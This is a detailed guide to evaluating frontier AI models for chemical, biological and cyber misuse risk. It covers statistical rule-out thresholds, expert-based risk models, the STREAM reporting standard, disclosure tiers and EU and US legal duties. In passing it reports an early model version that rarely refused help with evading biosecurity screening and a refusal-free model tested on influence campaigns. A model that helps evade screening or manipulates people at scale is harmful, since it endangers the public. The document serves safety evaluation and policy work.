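The developer in the example admits that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. A model that scored 30% on those questions and 70% on the rest would average 58%. Because that is below the 60% mark, the developer would rule out the capability even though the model did well on the questions that matter. It would be safer to apply the mark to the relevant questions alone.

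Developers have not always set such thresholds. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were detailed, but none specified concrete results that would have shown its conclusions about capability to be wrong.

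### Allowing for chance

In another example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a test with 48 questions. If a model gets 25 of them right, its score is 52%, which looks comfortably below a 60% mark. But the questions are only a sample of those the developer could have asked, and a different sample might have suited the model better. A rough 95% confidence interval for the model's true score is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

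where p is the observed score and n is the number of independent questions. For 25 out of 48, the interval is roughly 38% to 66%, so the result can't establish that the true score is below 60%. On 300 questions, a score of 52% has an interval of roughly 46% to 58%, which can.

| | 48 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score with an interval entirely below 60% | 22 correct (46%) | 163 correct (54%) |
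| Chance that a model with a true score of 52% scores that low | 24% | 81% |
| Chance that a model with a true score of 65% scores below 60% | 21% | 3% |

The last row shows the danger of comparing a raw score with the mark. On the shorter test, a model whose true score is above the mark would score below it about one time in five. The second row shows the drawback of being cautious with too few questions, since most models with a true score of 52% would not get a rule-out even though they should.

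A test can have fewer independent results than scored steps. The 48 questions in the example average six steps each, so a developer might claim 288 separate results. But the steps in one question concern the same procedure, and a model that understands the procedure tends to get several of them right. If the correlation between steps in the same question is 0.3, the 288 steps carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. A score of 52% would then have an interval of about 43% to 61%, which still includes the mark. Running the same questions ten times doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but leaves the sample of questions the same.

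The 60% baseline is uncertain too. If it came from 20 novices whose scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, its 95% interval would be about 54% to 66%. A developer can test more novices to narrow that range, or set the rule-out score below 54%.

A plan can then assign a meaning and an action to every result. The plan below is for a hypothetical developer using the 60% mark.

| Result | Meaning | Action agreed in advance |
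|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely below 60% | Strong evidence that the capability is absent | No extra safeguards for this threat model; test the next version |
| Interval includes 60% | Undecided | Add new questions, or assume that the capability is present |
| Interval entirely above 60% | Capability not ruled out | Run a harder test that has a rule-in score |
| Harder test reaches its rule-in score | Strong evidence that the capability is present | Strengthen the safeguards before release |

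The second row matters most under deadline pressure. Without a default, a developer can treat an inconclusive result as a pass because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

### Rare errors in ordinary use

The hospital needs a different calculation because it is looking for rare failures. Suppose it will launch the chatbot only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below its limit, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 independent, representative trials with no serious errors.

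A good chatbot could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a serious error. The hospital could instead plan a test that allows one error, but it would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. It must choose the number of trials and permitted errors beforehand, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

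The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Repeating 300 prompts ten times does not produce 3,000 independent trials, and a set of 3,000 exam questions would leave out the vague messages that real patients send. If 5% of the patients have kidney disease, a representative set of 3,000 would include only 150 of them. No errors in those 150 trials would show only that the error rate for these patients is below about 2%, which is 20 times the hospital's limit.

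If graders notice only 80% of the serious mistakes, the hospital needs about 3,750 trials in which they find none. If the hospital corrects the chatbot after a failure, it should start again with new prompts, because the old ones would mainly test whether the correction worked.

### How the format can change the conclusion

A threshold depends on the exact format of the test. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when choosing one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models in its harder recommended format, which required them to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format.

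From the first pair of scores alone, the newer model appears no better at troubleshooting, but the second pair shows a nine-point improvement. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

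Both models are now long out of date, but the comparison shows that a threshold means little on its own. Both would have scored above a 50% threshold in the easier format and below it in the harder one, partly because of guessing. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 60%. If the evaluator removes the options but keeps a 60% threshold, the same person will score only 47%.

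Human baselines should come from people who took the test in the same format as the model. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the results much easier to interpret. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But for the virology test, they acknowledge that they had to compare the model's score in an easier format with the experts' score in a harder one. That comparison makes the model look stronger than it should.

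### Why rule-outs are getting harder

Reed and colleagues call expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk, since a model that falls short of experts is less likely to replace them. This threshold became much less useful once leading models matched or beat experts on many of the tests. Zhang reports that in February 2026, when discussing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to show clearly with current methods that a model falls short of the next threshold.

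Later judgements support this. Anthropic divides chemical and biological capabilities into CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. The table uses Anthropic's system card from June 2026 and its card from September. For OpenAI, it uses the company's August announcement, its *Safety overview* (2026) from September and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

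| Date in 2026 | Model | Threshold | Developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-2 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| August | Astra, before release | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
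| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | High, biology and chemistry | Reached |

Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "reached" within about a month. A developer that treated the August result as a pass would have had very little time to prepare stronger safeguards. A verdict of "not crossed" also does not mean that a model poses little risk. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

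The remaining thresholds are hard to test partly because they concern experts. An evaluator can rule out help for a novice with an easy test that hundreds of undergraduates can take. Ruling out that a model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist requires tasks that such specialists find hard, and enough specialists to set a baseline. There may be only a few hundred of them in the world, and each may be good at different things.

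Some new tests are also too small to support a firm cutoff score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate would be about 50% to 86%, so it might be no better than random guessing. OpenAI labels the test exploratory, which is reasonable given its size. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities separately, which helps readers see which results are relevant to each threshold.

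Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run an influence campaign, and the score fell within the range associated with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. The test also measured performance only in simulation. The score therefore can't rule out the capability, but it is weak evidence that the model could manipulate real people on a large scale.

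When nobody can agree on an absolute threshold, comparing a model with earlier ones can still reveal problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological capabilities and no distinct step up. This doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities, because the earlier models were already highly capable. The report also found that, with the separate filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier test versions of OpenAI's models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

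Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The claim is too strong for weak models, which still fail easy tests, but it is fair for the most capable ones.

Developers have begun to rely less on a single pass mark. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. This makes sense when no test can give a clear answer, but a broad assessment is easier to adjust after seeing the results. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to those for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Anyone comparing the June and September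 judgements should first check that both used the same definition of CB-2.

### Turning test results into estimated harm

If a capability test isn't enough to make the decision, the evaluator can try to estimate the risk directly. The most detailed public attempt comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They argue that a capability threshold alone can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough.

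Each model estimates yearly economic losses as

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They divided each attack into steps, such as gaining access and running malicious code, and multiplied the chances of completing each step to get the attack's chance of success.

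They then linked the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench (40 security puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). An expert sees a benchmark task and assumes that an AI can complete it and every easier task. The expert then estimates, for example, how likely an attacker with that AI would be to gain access to a company's network. Repeating this for harder tasks produces a curve relating benchmark performance to risk.

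An invented ransomware example shows how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $22.2 million | 122% |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the expected loss more than doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four estimates were 30% too high, the estimated loss would be almost three times the true value.

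To represent this uncertainty, each expert gives a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's estimates together, so the final range reflects how much the experts disagree.

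The best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could complete every benchmark task led to higher estimates than the 2025 systems in all nine. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the evidence supports that advice.

### How far to trust the estimates

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Using a version of the Delphi method, the experts made estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. They also had the model simulate estimates for the ransomware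 scenario to compare them with the human ones.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | One | Nine |
| Probabilities | The reference for comparison | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as the number of actors | Wide disagreement, especially for harder tasks | Often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70% |
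| Increase in total risk | Much larger, in some cases by more than ten times | Much smaller |
| Effect of harder benchmark tasks | Total risk rises steadily | Total risk sometimes falls |

The close agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the totals agree as closely. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of the correct figure. The comparison also doesn't show that the humans were right, since nobody has measured the true effect of AI on these attacks.

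Some of the human estimates had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently after overlooking it, and another gave identical estimates for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.38 on average and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts seemed to adjust their confidence sensibly while others hardly did, although the group average could be wrong.

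At least one result from the simulated experts is probably an artifact of the method. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. One reason in the simulated experts' output was that attackers might waste time on unreliable tools, but their ranges also tended to be narrower and more even than the baseline. If the baseline has a 90% chance of a $1 million loss and a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, the average loss is $5.9 million. An estimator who considers only losses of $1 million to $3 million will produce a much lower average, even without believing that AI makes attacks less harmful.

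The link between the benchmarks and the harm also varies. AI increased the estimated risk most in the phishing scenario, mainly because it can write personalised emails and research their recipients. Neither benchmark tests those skills directly, so a higher score on either is weak evidence that phishing has become more dangerous. The risk models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

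Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are scarce and expensive. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using them to supplement or replace human experts, and recommended a structured process such as Delphi. However, Murray and colleagues found that further rounds did not improve their simulated experts' estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and were biased upward. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates tended to be lower than the humans'. A correction that improves estimates for one subject may therefore make them worse for another.

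Biological risk is harder still because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks must mostly reason about events that have not happened. Even the cyber data has large gaps, since attackers rarely publish their failures and companies may hide successful attacks. For biological risk, the paper recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity, and training them to judge their own uncertainty.

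These risk models are currently more useful for comparing scenarios and finding the assumptions that matter most than for predicting losses. They can also help decision makers choose a capability threshold before a test. Suppose the most they will accept is $5 million in added losses a year, and a benchmark has five tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. If the experts' average estimate is $2 million for an AI that can complete the third task and $9 million for one that can complete the fourth, the fourth task becomes the threshold. If some experts estimate $12 million for the third task, a cautious decision maker would set the threshold at the third task and publish the disagreement with it.

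## Writing the statement in the report and meeting legal requirements

Outsiders can judge a threshold only if the developer publishes the threat model behind it and enough about the test to connect the two. Developers usually publish this information in a model report, often called a system card, which describes the model and its tests. Several laws now require some of this information but leave most of the wording to the developer. The most detailed guidance on wording is in a voluntary standard for chemical and biological tests, and its criteria on threat models also suit other subjects.

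### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the source of the 60% rule-out example, sets out what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published version 1 in August 2025. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing, and it comes with a three-page template. Outsiders can use it to check whether a report has enough detail to assess the tests.

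The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baselines, and interpretation of results. For each criterion, a report gets no points if it misses any part of the minimum, half a point if it includes the full minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the additional details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as describing a human baseline or explaining why there isn't one, so no single test has to meet all 28.

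The first group, on threat relevance, has three criteria.

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Additional details, for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | The capability it measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities of concern | A clear link between this test and a specific threat model, a brief reason why the test is a suitable measure, and any major difference from real conditions |
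| Meaning of the result | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent, or a statement that the test isn't central to the safety assessment | The score ranges that would count as such evidence, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before or after the test |
| Example | One question or task with a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance to the threat |

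In the short sample text for the first criterion, an invented developer describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 and, at most, an undergraduate science degree, who are trying to make one of the most dangerous pathogens on a US government list. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them, so it would worry about a model that gave expert advice on those techniques in an accessible form. In the entry for a troubleshooting test, the developer adds that the questions don't specifically include pathogens with a history of use as weapons. A developer writing a real statement should also say how long the novices have and what access they have to the model, since either could change the result.

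Only information in the model report counts towards the grade. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores but the model report omits them, the report loses those points. This rule is strict but sensible, because few readers will look up the original paper for every test.

Version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift trials, though it gives some preliminary advice on uplift trials, such as to explain how the evaluators chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. It was still the latest version when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025. Its creators expected to revise it, so anyone who quotes a STREAM grade should give the version number.

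### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising the grades.

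The o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best results for any single test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. A developer that combined the best practice from all three reports would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully.

The reports often had complementary gaps, so each company could have fixed some of its omissions by copying a competitor. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the format of ProtocolQA, but didn't explain how its choice of format affected the virology results.

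None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving sample questions and full details of elicitation. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan, and the ability to provide one would help very different actors from the ability to provide the other.

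These grades are useful mainly for showing what reports commonly omit. Because the reports were unusually detailed, the grades probably overestimate how much a typical developer disclosed. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and graders with no connection to the standard might read some criteria differently. Only one of the three made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

### Grading a test from November 2026

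OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November 2026, lists the tests for each threshold separately. It also has a section on biological and chemical threat modelling, and it labels some other tests "additional informational assessments".

One of the biology tests, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can invent and implement new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. Turner quotes OpenAI's description at length. The table shows how that description alone scores on the three threat-relevance criteria.

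| Criterion | What the description includes | What it lacks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | The capability, and a reason for measuring it: scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate | The type of actor, the route to misuse, and how the tasks differ from weapons work | 0 |
| Meaning of the result | The label "exploratory" | Any score range, or a plain statement of the test's role in the safety assessment | 0 or 1 |
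| Example | The subjects of the tasks, such as enzyme function and protein stability | A task and a sample answer | 0 |

STREAM lets a developer describe each threat model once, as long as readers can work out which one applies to each test. The first grade would therefore rise to half a point if the card's threat-modelling section described an expert team trying to develop a new biological agent, because most readers would connect that description with this test. The actor matters because a new way to predict protein stability could help a specialist but would be almost useless to a novice.

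The second grade depends on how the grader reads the word "exploratory". Under STREAM, a test that isn't central to the safety assessment gets the full point if the report explicitly states that it isn't. A lenient grader could accept "exploratory" as such a statement, but a strict one could object that an exploratory test may still have influenced the decision.

OpenAI could fix most of this with a few sentences, such as "This test concerns an expert team seeking a new biological agent. It measures whether the model can invent useful research methods, but not whether anyone could make or release the agent. It did not affect our decision on the Critical threshold." OpenAI could include the last sentence only if it were true. For a sample task, OpenAI could use one it has retired from the test.

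A threat model can fit in one sentence. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. This definition covers the actor, the route and the help. The developer also has to connect each test to the definition and explain whether the test can still detect the capability.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that, as far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. The automated tests behind the September judgement were therefore at least three months old. Reusing tests makes models easier to compare, but a report should also state whether models can still score higher on them.

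Dates and model versions matter for outside tests too. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested the model with all its safeguards, with the separate filters off, and with no biological safeguards. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused to help with evading screening, but the early version with the filters off did not always refuse. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge either the model or the product.

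### What developers can publish safely

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from biological safety tests into three tiers to avoid helping attackers.

| Tier | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations, and a harmless or redacted example |
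| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific exploitable weaknesses, training data and private datasets |

STREAM asks for much less than a fully specified threat model, so putting full specifications in the second tier doesn't conflict with it. A developer can publish the actor's education and budget, the general type of weapon and the capability of concern, and share the particular pathogen and the detailed steps only with trusted readers. When in doubt, the developer can ask whether leaving out a detail would change an outsider's view of the test. By that standard, it can usually omit the pathogen's name but not the actor's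 education, which determines how hard the questions need to be.

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's document disagree about how much detail on elicitation to publish. For a full point, STREAM requires a detailed account of the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing limits. The Forum would share even a high-level account only with trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts want developers to publish one. It suggests that developers could publish general facts, such as whether the model had tools, and the number of hours they spent on elicitation. Hours alone are weak evidence, since a team can spend many of them on prompts that don't work.

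Under STREAM, a report can withhold sensitive details without losing points if the developer says that it shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publishes a statement about them. The statement needs to contain a judgement, such as "We reviewed the prompts and consider the elicitation adequate for this actor", and not just confirm that the body received the prompts.

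The outside body also needs to be free to criticise. SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It discloses its funding and refuses payment that depends on the results. It also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Even with these rules, an evaluator that relies on developers for early access may hesitate to offend them.

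Outside confirmation becomes more important as models become more dangerous. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a capability. The Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk once a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for security, but the public then has the least information about the most capable models.

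Developers should at least explain what kind of information they have withheld. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has a section on the scope of its redactions. The report also treats "threat modeling is sufficient" as a claim that Anthropic has to defend, so critics who think the company has missed a route to harm can challenge that claim directly.

### Complete reports of poor tests

A developer can score well on a checklist by carefully documenting a bad test. Suppose a developer asks a model 500 trivia questions about viruses and reports the graders, settings, confidence intervals and human scores perfectly, but omits the threat model. The report would lose the three threat-relevance points but could still earn 20 out of 23, or 87%. A reader who saw only the total could easily think the developer had good evidence about risk.

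STREAM accepts that a report on a badly flawed test can meet its standard, and it warns against using grades to judge whether a model is safe. It argues that complete reporting lets outsiders find the flaws. This is a good defence as long as someone competent reads the report, but it fails if companies, journalists or regulators start to treat the grade as a safety rating.

Readers can reduce the problem by looking at the threat-relevance criteria first, ignoring the total, and then judging separately whether the test measures an obstacle that the stated actor would face. The standard's scope can also distort a developer's choices. Version 1 does not grade uplift trials, so a developer that wanted a high score would do better to improve its description of a weak benchmark than to run a good trial.

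Stating a weak test's limits candidly can keep readers from concluding too much from it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that in its chemical test, the model chooses between set answers. It adds that higher accuracy doesn't by itself demonstrate an ability to help make chemical weapons, and that the test can't show whether the model would give hazardous help in a conversation. On biological weapons, the Beam team concludes that the model's added contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", a claim that can be checked because the team states the baseline.

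Most published results have too little documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects public test results and flags missing information. It covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The most common omissions were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. None of the results from tests of AI agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

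Developers were worse than outsiders at reporting these settings. In 180 cases where both had reported the same model on the same benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied an average of 16.6%. Such cases are rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. If a developer fixes a threshold but not the settings, the verdict may therefore depend on who runs the test.

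Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. This figure may understate how much documentation exists, because much of what they found came from existing benchmark summaries, which were available for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark probably had no summary, and the missing information may be in a paper that the system didn't collect. The study also didn't check whether reports described a threat actor, so it can't show how common that omission is.

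### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

A developer should keep track of which parts of its report the law requires, because leaving something out may be either poor practice or an offence. The table shows the legal requirements as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it | Relevance to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law, enforceable by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess systemic risks and document the tests |
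| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | Write risk scenarios and match the tests to them |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with extra duties for large companies | Publish thresholds, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Duties similar to California's |
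| STREAM, the Forum's tiers and NIST's draft AI 800-1 | Voluntary | Nobody | Detailed advice on content and wording |

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to cover the evaluation criteria, metrics, results and method for identifying limitations. The provider must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it. Neither Article 55 nor Annex XI requires the provider to describe a threat actor.

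The Code of Practice is more specific. Under Measure 2.2 of its safety and security chapter, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and decide how many to develop and how detailed to make them. Measure 3.2 commits them to running state-of-the-art evaluations that suit the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Measure 3.3, they build on these scenarios to model how each risk could lead to harm.

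Under Appendix 3 of the Code, test results should be valid inside and outside the test conditions, and others should be able to reproduce them. Signatories must minimise the chance of underestimating the model. Their elicitation must match both what the misuse actors in the scenario could realistically do and the tools and software of the expected use. A signatory therefore can't choose its elicitation properly until it has described the actor and the deployment.

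Companies don't have to sign the Code. Under Article 55, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must show that they comply by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to any of its models that qualify. Failing to write a Measure 2.2 scenario does not itself breach the Act, though a provider without scenarios may find it hard to show that it has assessed its risks.

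Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

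SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new frontier model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

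The California law specifies the target harm but not the actor. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely directs the model through every stage of an attack, the attack may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes. A developer that tests only for the risks defined in the law could miss this obvious way to misuse a coding model.

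New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so summaries of the bill passed in June 2025 are unreliable guides to the amended law. The two laws still differ in some ways. New York, for example, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. Companies should check the amended statute before January.

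These rules also apply to models that developers use only internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, three regulatory frameworks, including the EU Code (which applies only to its signatories), require developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. A company whose engineers use a stronger, less restricted model than the public version needs a separate statement for that use, because the threat actor might be a malicious employee or the model itself, and the public product's filters may be irrelevant.

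### A completed statement

The statement below is for an invented company that sells a hosted coding assistant to small firms. The company trained its own model, which is too small for the special duties in the laws above to apply, so the statement is voluntary.

| Line | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open version 2.1 to all paying customers in January 2027. The company wrote this statement before testing began. |
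| Target harm | Theft of payment details from small online shops. |
| Threat actor | One person with basic programming skills, no security training, $1,000 and 40 hours. The company estimates 20 attempts a year. |
| Scenarios | A: This person uses the assistant to break into a shop that runs up-to-date software. B: A shop owner asks for a new checkout page, and the assistant's code exposes payment details. |
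| Deployment | Hosted, through ordinary paid accounts. The assistant can edit and run code in a customer's project but can't connect to other websites. Filters are on, and staff check flagged accounts within one working day. |
| Users | Firms with fewer than 50 employees, working in English. People who can't program write half of the test requests. |
| Threshold | The company will accept two thefts a year in scenario A. A: None of 30 testers who match the actor, each attacking a different simulated shop, gets payment details. B: Security reviewers find no serious flaw in 300 different jobs. Any failure postpones the launch. |
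| Exclusions | Skilled criminal groups, because the company can't recruit comparable testers; shop employees, who already have access; other languages, which the product doesn't support; biological weapons, because the model knows less biology than existing downloadable models. |
| Permitted conclusion | If both tests meet their thresholds, the company may say, with 95% confidence for each, that under these conditions this actor succeeds in fewer than 10% of attempts, and fewer than 1% of ordinary jobs contain a serious flaw. It may not call the assistant "safe" or apply the results to excluded cases. The conclusion expires when the model, tools or safeguards change. |

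The numbers follow from the risk the company is willing to accept. With 20 attempts a year, a 10% success rate would mean two thefts. Thirty failures in a row rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Similarly, 300 jobs with no serious flaw rule out a rate of 1%, if the reviewers catch every flaw.

The second claim is weaker for people who can't program, and they most need protection because they are the least likely to notice a mistake in the code. They supply only 150 of the jobs, and 150 successes show only that their failure rate is below about 2%. The company should publish that figure beside the overall one.

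The estimate of 20 attempts is the least certain number in the statement. If there were 100 attempts, a success rate just under 10% could mean almost ten thefts a year. The company should explain where the estimate came from and, after launch, compare it with the number of accounts it closes for attempted attacks.

If the company decided to release the model's weights, the target harm and scenario B could stay as they are, but the other lines would have to change.

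| Line | Change if the company releases the weights |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish a model that the company can never fully withdraw. |
| Threat actor | Add skilled groups that can fine-tune the model. The novice may use a copy that somebody else has altered. Estimate the number of attempts again. |
| Scenario A | The attacker runs an altered copy with internet access and hacking tools. |
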